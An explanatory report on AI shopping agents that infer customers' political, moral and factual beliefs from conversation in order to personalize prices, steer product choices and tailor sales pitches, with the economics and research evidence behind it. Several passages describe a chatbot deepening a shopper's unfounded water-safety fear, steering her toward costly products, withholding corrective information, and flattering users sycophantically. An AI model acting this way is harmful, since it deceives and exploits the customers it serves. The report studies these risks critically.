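# AI agents that infer customers' beliefs to personalize prices and persuasion

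## How a customer's beliefs can affect a price or a sales pitch

Online sellers have long tailored advertisements, product rankings and sometimes prices to what they know about a customer. AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also talk with a customer and estimate from her words what she believes about politics, morality and matters of fact. A seller could use that estimate to set a price for her alone, to choose which arguments to make to her, or both. Economists call the practice of setting individual prices "personalized pricing," and many critics call it "surveillance pricing."

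Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot about a water filter for her kitchen. Over a few messages, she says that her town's tap water isn't safe, that the water authority would never admit it, and that with two small children she can't take the risk. She wanted only product advice, but she has disclosed a factual belief (tap water is unsafe), a political one (the authority doesn't deserve trust) and a moral one (she owes her children protection, almost whatever it costs).

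### From her words to a price

*Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, divides personalized pricing into three steps. The firm collects data about a customer, estimates her willingness to pay (the highest price at which she would still buy), and chooses a price. When the data are a conversation, the seller's system also estimates her beliefs from what she says before it estimates her willingness to pay.

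That step needs only her text and a language model to read it, though notes from earlier chats would help. It produces what privacy specialists call inferred data, which is information that a system has estimated about a person and the person never stated. Gonzaga's examples include income, health status and political ideology. The shopper volunteered her remark about the water authority, but if the system concludes that she will also dismiss official test results, or that she votes a certain way, those conclusions are inferred. They may also be wrong, since people who complain about their tap water sometimes just mean that it leaves chalk in the kettle.

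Estimating her willingness to pay is harder because no seller observes it. As Gonzaga points out, a firm sees only whether a visitor bought at the price on offer. It therefore needs records of many customers' characteristics, the prices they saw and what they did, and a statistical model that links the three. To use beliefs, a store would have to add belief estimates to those records or trust a language model's guess. Even the direction of a belief's effect is uncertain. The shopper's fear of the tap water and her sense of duty probably raise what she would pay, but her distrust might extend to the store and lower it. Her beliefs also don't show what she can afford.

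To set the price, the store combines the estimate with its costs and its rivals' prices. It has reason to charge less than the estimate, because it loses the sale if the estimate is too high and a competitor may undercut it. Gonzaga describes an experiment in which members of the public played competing sellers and knew exactly what each fictional buyer would pay. They charged about 64% of that amount on average, however many rivals they faced. Personalized pricing also requires some market power and an obstacle to resale. A boxed water filter is poorly suited to it because a neighbour offered a lower price could buy one for the customer. A subscription for replacement cartridges would suit the seller better because it is tied to the customer's account.

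Choosing a message requires much less information than setting a personalized price. The store needs only a guess at the shopper's beliefs and a system that can write, not purchase records or an estimate of what she would pay. For this shopper, the chatbot might begin with contaminants and children's health, leave out the improved taste of the coffee, and cite an independent laboratory instead of the water authority. Changing a message's content to fit its recipient is called tailoring. It can also affect the price, because a message that deepens her worry may raise the amount she would pay.

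### Who could run the chain

A retailer could infer customers' beliefs and use them to personalize prices and sales pitches without outside help, since it controls the chatbot, the purchase records and the prices. Amazon advertises that its shopping assistant, which it renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, remembers household facts and tastes that customers mention, such as having two sporty sons, owning a dog that sheds or preferring organic produce. When the dog's owner asks about a robot vacuum cleaner, the assistant stresses pet hair. Amazon also offers personalized deals based on a customer's browsing, cart and wish list, and its description mentions no use of beliefs. More than 300 million customers used the assistant in 2025, according to Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026).

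Platforms that connect shops and shoppers tend to have more data than the shops do, but less control over the price. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes how Gemini, the company's language model, writes advertising text to suit a person's question. Gemini can also assemble a deal for that search from promotions a retailer has uploaded, within limits the retailer sets. Google had introduced this scheme, called Direct Offers, to show discounts to shoppers who are ready to buy.

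The maker of a general assistant learns about much more than its users' shopping. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it matches ads to the topic of a conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. It gives advertisers only aggregate figures and does not allow ads near topics such as health or politics. Under those rules, a filter company would never learn what the shopper believes, but her words would still help determine which ad she sees.

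Warren (2026), a US senator, wrote to Google that its retail partners' agents could use shopping, search and chat history to charge "the highest amount a user is likely to pay". Her letter gives no example of this happening. Google had already answered similar criticism from Lindsay Owens, head of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said that "upselling" in its plans means showing premium options, and that Direct Offers can only lower a price or add a perk such as free shipping. This leaves part of the concern unanswered, because if a store gives discounts only to customers who seem reluctant, eager customers pay more than reluctant ones even if the store never raises a price.

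### The economics in one example

A uniform price is one price for every customer. Suppose the filter costs the store $50 to supply and three people want one. The worried shopper would pay up to $200, a second customer $130 and a third $100. The store's most profitable uniform price is $130. At that price it sells two filters and makes a $160 profit, compared with $150 at either $100 or $200.

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. At the uniform price, the worried shopper has a surplus of $70, the second customer has none, and the third doesn't buy. In the textbook account of a monopolist given by Oxera, an economics consultancy, buyers get part of the possible gain from trade, the seller gets part, and the rest is lost because some sales never happen. Here the loss is $50, the difference between what the third customer would have paid and the cost of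 supplying her.

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same good for reasons other than cost. Economists still classify it by the three degrees that Arthur Pigou set out in 1920.

Under first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, each customer pays the most she is willing to pay. Gonzaga treats this as a theoretical benchmark, since no firm knows its customers that well. Second-degree discrimination requires no knowledge of individuals. The store offers a plain filter jug and an expensive under-sink model, and customers choose between them. Third-degree discrimination divides customers into groups by a visible characteristic, such as student status, and sets a price for each group. A store that could recognise people who fear their tap water could set a separate price for them too.

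| Pricing | Worried shopper pays | Second customer pays | Third customer pays | Store's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | $130 | $130 | does not buy | $160 | $70 |
| Two groups, worried and not worried | $200 | $100 | $100 | $250 | $30 |
| Perfect discrimination | $200 | $130 | $100 | $280 | $0 |

With group prices, the worried shopper pays $70 more, the second customer saves $30 and the third can now buy. Other numbers would give other results, but the example shows why economists don't condemn the practice outright. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* that the marketing professor Z. John Zhang made a similar argument at a US Senate hearing in August 2026. He said personalized prices can let people buy a product they couldn't afford if everyone were charged the same price.

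*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes how a seller's pricing options depend on what it knows about its customers. A firm that can estimate how much one customer is willing to pay can set a price for that customer alone. If it can only rank customers into groups, it can set a price for each group, and if it knows nothing about individuals, it must price for the whole population. Real systems fall somewhere between the first two cases, with groups that may shrink towards a single person. An OECD paper therefore describes personalized pricing as blurring the line between first-degree (individual) and third-degree (group) price discrimination.

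These sums are correct only if the worried shopper is right about her water. If the water is safe, and the filter's only benefit is better-tasting tea worth $40 to her, her actual surplus is that $40 minus the price. She loses $90 at the uniform price and $160 at the personal one, though in both cases she believes she bought well.

### Practices that resemble personalized pricing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes personalized pricing as using personal data to set prices based on what a company thinks an individual will spend. Personalized pricing includes individual discounts as well as surcharges. The FTC now prefers this term to "surveillance pricing", which it used in earlier work. Novak (2026) notes in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* that the two terms refer to the same thing and that people choose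 between them partly for their connotations.

Dynamic pricing changes prices over time with supply and demand, for all customers alike, as when Uber fares rise at rush hour. If the store charged everybody more for filters during a contamination scare, that would be dynamic pricing. Prices can also differ between customers without any use of personal data. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that shoppers on the grocery service Instacart saw different prices for identical goods in the same store. Instacart said it had assigned them to test groups at random.

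Insurers and lenders also use personal data to charge individuals different prices. A driver with three accidents pays more because the insurer expects to pay out more on her policy. That difference reflects cost, so it is not price discrimination. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the same data could also help an insurer guess which customers will never shop around. The water filter costs the same to supply whatever the buyer believes, so basing its price on her beliefs is clearly price discrimination in the economist's sense.

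Steering influences which product a customer picks without changing any prices. The chatbot could show the worried shopper a $400 under-sink system first and mention the $40 jug last, or not at all. Google's "premium options" would count as steering. Steering can cost a customer as much as a higher price would, and she could not detect it by comparing prices with a neighbour.

### Why a belief differs from a taste

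Sellers have always worked with tastes. Someone who likes steel better than plastic will pay more for a steel jug, and there is no fact about which she could be mistaken. The shopper's belief about her water can be false. WFTV, a television station in Florida, reported on a man who spent $4,000 on a filter and an ultraviolet lamp because he was "totally convinced" that his water was unsafe. County tests found it safe and free of bacteria. Such fears are not always groundless. EHN's *Scammers targeting U.S. homes with fake water contamination alerts and testing offers* cites Flint and Jackson, two American cities with histories of contaminated water. A seller who reads only the customer's words learns that she is afraid and nothing about whether she should be. (Whether a moral belief can be false in the same way is a question philosophers dispute. The price of a filter does not wait on the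 answer.)

Talking can also change people's beliefs, more directly than it changes their tastes, because people hold beliefs for reasons and someone else can supply new ones. Door-to-door sellers of water treatment have long used this to raise what customers are willing to pay and then charge accordingly. The Minnesota Department of Health's *MDH Water Scams* describes salespeople who run kitchen "tests" that detect harmless natural minerals, present the result as contamination, and then make a "one-time only" offer on a system whose price they may have inflated.

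A conversation can just as easily correct a customer's mistaken belief. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Beware of Water Treatment Scams* directs residents to the annual quality report that each public water system issues, and a chatbot could do the same. That might save the shopper the cost of a filter, or show her which contaminant she has and which cheap filter removes it. The store has a reason to avoid this advice, since it could lose a sale or sell a cheaper filter, but a store that wants her to come back also has some reason to be honest.

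Finally, laws and company policies treat some beliefs as more sensitive than product preferences. Meta (2025) uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize advertising but says it excludes religious, political and philosophical views. Such exclusions are easiest to apply when the topic is explicit. The shopper's distrust of the water authority came up in a conversation about a kitchen appliance, so a filter for political topics could easily miss it.

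### What conversation adds

Shopping commonly meant haggling before the Philadelphia retailer John Wanamaker introduced fixed prices in the 1860s, according to CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*. Haggling required the seller to size up the customer, and sellers in some trades still do this. O'Reilly's *First-degree discrimination*, an extract from a handbook on pricing, explains that a used-car salesman asks friendly questions about work and home to find out what the buyer can pay. But salesmen are expensive, and each can talk to only one buyer at a time.

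Online shops track customers' behaviour instead of asking them questions as a salesman would. Nordqvist lists the kinds of data that the FTC found pricing firms could use, including location, past purchases, mouse movements and items left in an online cart. Such data can show that the shopper looked at filters four times in a week, but the seller has to guess why, whereas in conversation she gives the reason herself.

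An agent can also ask the customer questions. *RealWorldShop (2026)*, a test of AI shopping assistants, instructs the agent to "clarify hidden needs" and to keep a running record of firm requirements, softer preferences, rejected products and the reasons for rejecting them. This is meant to produce a good recommendation, and it helps shoppers who have only a vague idea of what they want. But a seller could use the same record to estimate how much a shopper would pay. If she turns down a filter as too expensive, the agent learns something about her limit and can change the offer or the argument in its next message. Older systems that relied on browsing history couldn't ask questions and had to wait for her next visit to try something else.

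An agent can keep much of what it learns after a conversation ends. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization (2026)* examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between chats, and found that the system made more than 95% of them without the user asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait (2026)* analysed 2,050 memory entries from chat histories that users had donated. In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes press figures, apparently from the same study, that 52% of the entries contained "psychological insights". These studies show that an assistant can build up a picture of a person without her asking it to. ChatGPT is not a seller, though, and neither study shows anyone using these notes to set a price.

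The filter example does not show whether language models can infer beliefs like the shopper's accurately enough to be profitable, or whether any company already uses them to do so. It also does not show who would gain or lose, which depends on both the price and whether the customer is mistaken. Even if the practice is feasible and profitable, it may be illegal under rules on pricing, personal data or deceptive selling.

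## Inferring political, moral and factual beliefs from text

Researchers were guessing private traits from online behaviour well before today's chatbots existed. In 2013, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues guessed them from Facebook likes. The older method needs a classifier, a program that sorts people or texts into categories. To build one for politics, researchers have to collect thousands of posts by people whose politics they already know.

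A language model doesn't need such a collection, because its training text already contains people's words, interests and attitudes side by side. From this text, the model learns roughly which ones go together. In the United States, for example, whether someone drives a pickup truck or an electric car is a clue to how they vote. Whoever runs the model can use thousands of such clues by asking it a question in plain English.

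Privacy researchers call this attribute inference. In the formal definition from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the operator puts instructions before and after a person's text, and the model returns a guess for each attribute on a list. The operator can improve the prompt but does not change the model. For the water-filter shopper, a store would need a short prompt asking the model whether the customer trusts public authorities, with a confidence rating for the answer.

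Staab and colleagues brought the technique to wide attention in 2023. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), they showed that language models can infer attributes such as age, location and occupation from indirect clues in a person's writing. Someone can look up those facts, but beliefs are harder to test because researchers need an independent record of what each person believes, and the best records are of party politics.

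### Political beliefs

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, half from a conservative forum and half from a Democratic one. The Reddit users had not stated a party, so the researchers chose people whose comments other forum members had voted up. As a check, five of the researchers read a sample of such comments and guessed the party correctly 85% of the time on average.

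For each Reddit user, the team collected up to 100 recent comments from elsewhere on the site and joined the comments from each forum into one text. They asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, to name the writer's party and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

They report the results as F1 scores. Precision is the share of people labelled Republican who really are Republicans, and recall is the share of actual Republicans whom the model labels correctly. F1 combines the two:

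F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lee and colleagues average the F1 scores for the two parties. With groups of equal size, random guessing scores about 0.5, and a score of 0.8 means the model classifies roughly four in five people correctly.

From a single text, the models did only a little better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were about as good as chance, but its most confident ones scored above 0.8.

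The team used those ratings to combine each person's texts into one prediction. Suppose GPT-4o labels three of a user's texts Democratic with confidence 1 and two Republican with confidence 4. A majority vote gives "Democrat." A confidence-weighted average weights each label by its confidence, so Republican gets 8 of the 11 points and the result is "Republican." The maximum-confidence method keeps only the texts with the highest rating and takes a majority vote among them, which also gives "Republican." This method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons.

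| Texts GPT-4o read | F1 per text | F1 per user, maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, political | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Debate.org, other topics | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Reddit, political | 0.776 | 0.829 |
| Reddit, other topics | 0.606 | 0.799 |

The rise from 0.606 to 0.799 on non-political Reddit text probably overstates what a seller could learn from small talk. GPT-4o had sorted the forums into topics by their descriptions, and the "non-political" ones included climateskeptics (under science), Anarcho_Capitalism (philosophy) and MarchAgainstNazis (society). When Lee and colleagues used a trained classifier to remove texts that looked political, the score per user fell to 0.722. It was also lower, at 0.689, when they averaged over five separate portions of the data. The score per text was the same in that test, so the score per user was probably lower because each portion held fewer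 texts by any one person.

On Debate.org, GPT-4o's score depended heavily on the topic. It scored 0.742 on arguments about religion, 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health, but lower on sports, music, fashion and films. It did best on topics that were close to politics in wording or attracted the same people. Its guesses tended to be more confident when the text included words such as "abortion" and "tax," or "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift." A conversation about water safety might therefore reveal more about a customer's beliefs than one about shoes.

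The study covers two parties in one country, and everyone in it had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum. Many ordinary customers have mild, mixed or no political views, and a model that can only answer "Republican" or "Democrat" will mislabel them.

Both models also date from 2024. Research with newer models measures related abilities but doesn't repeat this test. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), GPT-4.2 tried to pick out one fact about a user from a set of plausible alternatives, and with a single query it succeeded about 55% of the time. That figure combines political leanings with religion, occupation, nationality, location and interests. Current models are very likely better than GPT-4o at spotting faint clues, but plenty of comments about football contain none.

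### Why weak cues add up

Bayes' rule shows how a pile of poor clues can produce a good guess. Its odds form is:

odds after the cues = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how much more common a cue is among people who hold a belief than among people who don't. Suppose half of a store's customers distrust the water authority, so the odds before any cue are 1 to 1, and a certain turn of phrase is 1.5 times as common among them as among the other customers. One such cue raises the probability that a customer distrusts the authority to 60%. Two raise it to 69%, three to 77% and four to 84%. Five multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which gives a probability of 88%.

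The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent, meaning that among people with the same belief, one cue makes another neither more nor less likely. Real cues are rarely independent. If the five cues are five mentions of hunting, the last four add almost nothing, and the correct answer stays close to 60%. A system that multiplied them would produce 88%, which is far too high.

The Reddit results show signs of this. After the stricter filter, GPT-4o scored 0.578 per text. If a model classified each text correctly 58% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over twenty texts would be right for about three people in four. The users in the sample had about 23 texts each on average before filtering, yet the majority vote scored only 0.613, probably partly because errors cluster by person. A Democrat who hunts, drives a pickup and lives in rural Texas looks like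 a Republican in many of his texts, so adding more of them doesn't correct the error.

### Moral beliefs

The moral content of a text is easier to identify than the moral beliefs of its author. Much of the research in this area uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs, such as care/harm and authority/subversion. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) gives the example of a post about heartbreak at seeing children separated from their families at a border. A model can correctly label this post as care without estimating how much weight its author gives to care when it conflicts with, say, respect for the law.

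To test inferences about the author, researchers need people's writing and the same people's answers to a moral questionnaire. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses such a dataset, with 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people. The task is to predict whether each author scored high or low on each foundation. Even perfect predictions would be coarse. They could show that the water-filter shopper cares strongly about preventing harm, as most parents do, but not what she thinks she owes her children.

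*AI and My Values* (2026) studied a setting closer to a shopping conversation. A language model read people's casual chats and estimated how important each of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values was to them. The participants also filled in Schwartz's survey. When they compared charts of the two results without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey's chart represented them better and 25% preferred the model's.

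On 8 of the 19 values, the model's scores were more internally consistent than the survey's. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a stereotype applied uniformly is also consistent. The model did worst on values that had never come up in the chats, and a short conversation about a kitchen appliance wouldn't bring up most values. The evidence on moral beliefs is limited compared with that on politics, and it does not show that a model can infer someone's moral views from sales conversations.

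### Factual beliefs

Customers often state factual beliefs outright. The shopper said her tap water wasn't safe, so an agent can record that belief without inferring it. The difficult parts are working out what else she believes, noticing when she changes her mind, and telling whether she is wrong.

Most tests in this area come from research on "theory of mind," the ability to keep track of what others know and think. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) uses artificial dialogues, on subjects such as restaurant bookings and medical consultations, in which a speaker's belief changes at a planned point. A model then answers questions such as what the speaker believed before the fifth turn. A sales agent would need this skill to notice that its own explanation had reassured or alarmed a customer.

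*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) distinguishes false beliefs, which contradict the known facts, from unsupported beliefs, which neither the dialogue nor the known facts can confirm or refute. In its examples, people search a building and form beliefs about what is in each room, so a complete record of the truth exists. A store that has only a shopper's words has no such record, so it could only classify her belief as unsupported.

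Neither benchmark tests whether a model can predict a customer's unstated misconceptions, such as the belief that boiling water removes lead. A dishonest seller would most like to make this inference, but the evidence that models can do so is weaker than it is for political or moral beliefs.

### What questions and stored memory add

Asking customers a question usually works better than guessing. Suppose distrustful customers are eight times as likely as others to answer "no" when the chatbot asks whether they have seen the town's latest water test and found it convincing. A "no" is then slightly stronger evidence of distrust than the five weak cues above combined. The question also sounds like ordinary product advice, so the customer has little reason to think she is disclosing a political attitude.

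Experiments on how models respond to political information also suggest that explicit statements influence them more than indirect cues. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models read short biographies of a user, and a stated ideology shifted the models' own positions far more than race, gender, age or education did. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models a user's political label, a user's stated opinion, or both. The label and the opinion each shifted the models' answers on 450 policy dilemmas, but together they generally had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This is perhaps because the cues overlap, since someone's opinion on carbon taxes already reveals much of what the label would.

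Stored conversations give a system more information, though little of it is openly political. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information, but only 1.5% of those messages revealed political views and 3% revealed religion.

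The researchers then removed messages in which people described themselves and had Llama-3.3-70B guess their voting preference and religion from the rest. They knew how 212 Indian users had voted in 2024. The model's F1 score for voting preference was 0.52 from ChatGPT histories, which is low in absolute terms but better than the 0.46 from the same people's Google searches or the 0.29 from their YouTube viewing. India has many parties, so these figures aren't comparable with Lee's. Religion was easier to infer, with scores of 0.71 from ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. A company that holds both kinds of record could presumably make better predictions than it could from either alone.

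AI models may be able to roughly infer a person's politics from two weeks of ordinary chat. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions, with an average of about 90 questions each. Two models then tried to describe each student's politics. The students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both models often declined to guess, usually because nothing political had come up. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, since people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves.

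A seller might even learn a belief from the customer's own assistant. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave current models a fictional user's stored memories, some of which pointed to a sensitive attribute such as religion, illness or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model that saw only the messages and replies could infer the attribute from requests the assistant had added. With three guesses and five sample replies per case, it succeeded in 16% to 25% of cases, after subtracting lucky guesses. These are the newest models in any of this research, and the result suggests that they can avoid stating a belief much more easily than they can avoid revealing it indirectly.

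### Do models form an internal estimate of the user?

Other researchers look for estimates that a language model forms without being asked, unlike the guesses described so far. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple statistical model used to predict something, such as the user's age, from those numbers.

Chen and colleagues published an influential study of this kind in 2024. Their probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94% to 98% accuracy, which they took as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that the scores alone can't support this. A basic classifier that counted words and fragments of words, with no language model involved, scored between 92% and 98% on the same conversations.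 Language models played the users in these conversations, and a model told to play a wealthy customer may well exaggerate the signs of wealth, so a probe could score highly just by picking up the wording.

Better evidence comes from steering, in which researchers push a model's activations in the direction that a probe associates with some attribute and see how its behavior changes. In *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, the same Llama model answered 1,000 school arithmetic problems correctly, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model abandoned its correct answer 62% of the time. Steering towards "educated user" raised this to 97%, and steering the other way lowered it to 39%. An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect. So even if the original probe scores are unconvincing, something in the activations that correlates with a user's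 education affects how the model treats her.

The closest equivalent for political beliefs is *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B was shown a single tweet by a member of Congress and asked for the writer's party, and it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that given one random Republican tweet and one random Democratic tweet, it can tell which is which about 94 times in 100. Tam concludes that the model holds more partisan information than its answers show. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the probe was trained on labelled tweets and the prompted model was not. Garg's objection may apply here too, since politicians' tweets are full of party vocabulary.

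Steering the model in the partisan direction changed what it wrote. It completed a sentence about a $15 minimum wage with a study showing gains for workers when steered left, and with one showing costs to families when steered right. This demonstrates control over the slant of the model's text, but not that the model had inferred a particular user's politics, because no user was involved.

*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) also finds that a model's activations can carry information about political preferences that its answers don't fully reveal. These findings have limited practical value for sellers for now, because a store that rents a model from OpenAI or Google sees only the answers. It would have to run an open model itself to read the activations.

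A model's estimate of a customer's beliefs matters to her only if it changes what she is told, and often it doesn't. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the students also rated explanations of ten policy issues, written with and without access to their chat history. Access alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had guessed those views correctly, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found a similar effect when they put a fictional person's remarks into ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions without stating her politics. Its answers took on reasoning and vocabulary that matched the politics the remarks implied.

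The form in which a system stores information about a user also affects its responses. Jain's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro descriptions of personal conflicts in which the user had behaved badly. Compared with having no history, having a student's raw chat history made the model 12 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user. A short profile distilled from that history raised the likelihood by 45 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain much of the gap, but a commercial system would probably include such an instruction too.

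### How the guesses go wrong

The simplest error is to forget how rare a belief is. Lee's samples were half Republican and half Democratic, which is convenient for measurement, but most beliefs a store would want to infer aren't split so evenly. Suppose only 5% of customers believe that the water authority is hiding contamination. The five independent cues that raised the probability from 50% to 88% would now raise it to only 29%. A chatbot that treated everyone with those cues as a believer would be wrong about seven in ten of them.

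Models that rely on stereotypes repeatedly misjudge the same people. Zaman and Garimella read a model's explanations for its guesses about age, gender and country, and found that it took technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Guesses about beliefs use the same kind of association, so every store that uses a similar model is likely to mislabel a customer whose views are unusual for her background, and she has no easy way to find out. Stores can reduce these errors a little by ignoring guesses that the model rates as doubtful, but a stereotype can make a model confident in a wrong guess.

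Finally, people don't always mean what they type. Zaman and Garimella note that a riddle written in the first person discloses nothing about the person who sends it, though a careless system could take it as a confession. Members of Debate.org may argue a side for practice. A shopper might joke that the water company is poisoning her, paste in a message from her mother, who wants the filter, or exaggerate her worries in the hope of better service. A human salesman would catch some of this from her tone of voice, but none of these studies measures how often a model catches it. If the system stores memories, one misread joke could affect every later conversation with her.

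## Estimating willingness to pay from what a customer believes

A store that has worked out what a customer believes still has to estimate how the belief affects what she will pay. A factual belief changes how much she expects to benefit from a product. A moral belief can make her care how the product was made, and a political belief can affect how much she values a brand or the people who run it.

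### From a belief to an amount

The effect of a factual belief is the easiest to write down. For a product that protects against some harm:

willingness to pay = p × L + other benefits

Here p is the probability the customer gives to the harm the product would prevent, and L is the loss she would avoid, in dollars. The water-filter shopper would pay up to $200. If better-tasting tea is worth $40 to her, the other $160 could come from a belief that the tap water has a 4% chance of making one of her children ill, and that the illness would be as bad for her as losing $4,000. If a test result persuaded her that the chance was only 1%, she would pay up to $80.

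The formula also shows how little a single remark reveals. Someone who says her tap water isn't safe might put the risk at 1% or at 10%, and with the same L those beliefs imply limits of $80 and $440. Another parent might agree that the risk is 4% but expect nothing worse than an upset stomach. If she puts the loss at $1,000, her limit is also $80. The limit also depends on the alternatives, since a shopper who can get the same protection from $90 of bottled water has no reason to pay $160 for it, however frightened she is.

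People don't reliably weigh risks this way either. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each. One question described a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk. The vaccine was the smaller risk, yet about 45% of people refused it. The researchers also built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's other answers and telling it to respond as that person. Only 4% of the twins refused. A store that uses a language model to estimate what a worried customer would pay may therefore get an estimate that fits a calmer, more consistent person.

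Moral and political beliefs add to or subtract from willingness to pay without changing what the product does. A customer who objects to sweatshops may pay more for an equally warm shirt made under better conditions, or less for coffee from a company whose chief executive disagrees with her about guns. Such a belief affects the price she would accept only if she knows the relevant fact about the product and cares enough to spend money on it. The categories overlap, since the shopper's distrust of the water authority is political but raises her willingness to pay mainly by raising p.

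### How much politics and morality change what people pay

The clearest monetary estimate comes from a coffee experiment. Hou and Poliquin (2024), in *Political Consumerism*, set up a small online coffee company and asked 1,198 people to choose between a chance to win a bag of its coffee and an equal chance to win a cash bonus of $0.25 to $4. Some participants first read a message in which the chief executive defended gun rights. When the choice was private, the message made supporters of stricter gun laws 18 percentage points less likely to pick the coffee.

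To express this as a price, the researchers treated the bonus a person gave up as the price of the coffee and fitted a demand curve to the choices. They estimated that the price would have to fall by 75% to make up for the message, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 90%. Participants who had read the message attached more importance to the chief executive's values but not to the coffee's quality, so the effect seems to come from politics rather than a suspicion that the coffee was bad.

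A seller who wants to charge more would be more interested in the people who agreed with the message. They would need an estimated 83% discount to accept coffee from a neutral company instead, but only 68 participants wanted looser gun laws, and the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that politics can lower willingness to pay than that it can raise it. The stakes were also small, because participants had a 1 in 12 chance of winning each prize, which made even the $4 bonus worth only about 33 cents on average. People may be less willing to act on their principles when making a $200 purchase.

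In another experiment, described in a London School of Economics blog post, consumers were almost twice as likely to buy when the seller belonged to their party. In a related experiment, people accepted lower pay to work for a member of their own party, and the effect was as large as that of relevant work experience.

The best evidence on real spending comes from card payments. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) studied 116 occasions when American companies took a public position on a divisive issue such as gun control, abortion or gay rights. Their data cover about a fifth of all US consumption. They identified cardholders' views from donations to campaign groups and charities, then compared spending at each company with a forecast of what it would have been without the stance. For a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about, donors who agreed spent 19% more at the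 company over the next month, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. Smaller differences remained a year later.

These responses are large given that most people in both groups presumably hadn't heard the news. But few stances become so well known. The median one reached about 3% of consumers, and most products have no political meaning. Higher spending also doesn't necessarily mean higher willingness to pay. A customer who visits a restaurant more often because she likes its politics may still leave if it raises its prices.

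This evidence doesn't separate moral conviction from party politics, because views on abortion or guns usually involve both. The effect on purchases may be weaker for less partisan issues. Panagopoulos and colleagues (2020), who studied how shoppers respond to companies' political allegiances, cite a field experiment in which the preference for fair-trade coffee was weak compared with concerns about price and quality. *Fast Fashion or Clean Clothes*, a study of demand for ethically made clothing, also suggests limits on how much firms could profit by advertising workers' rights.

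What customers say in conversation may also be a poor guide to what they will pay. Conway and Boxell note that most consumers say they have bought or avoided something because of a company's values, but that some researchers suspect many of these claims don't reflect what people actually do. Customers can tell a chatbot that they always buy ethically without having to act on it, so a store that raised its price because of such a remark could easily lose the sale.

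### Estimating a budget from how an agent shops

The way a customer shops may also reveal what she would pay, even if she expresses no belief about the product. Alavi and Nozari tested this with an AI agent that bought wireless headphones for an imaginary consumer. The agent talked for up to four turns with a seller agent, which had five headphone models in stock at prices from $50 to $400. A third AI system then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It had no price list, but it could see any prices mentioned in the conversation.

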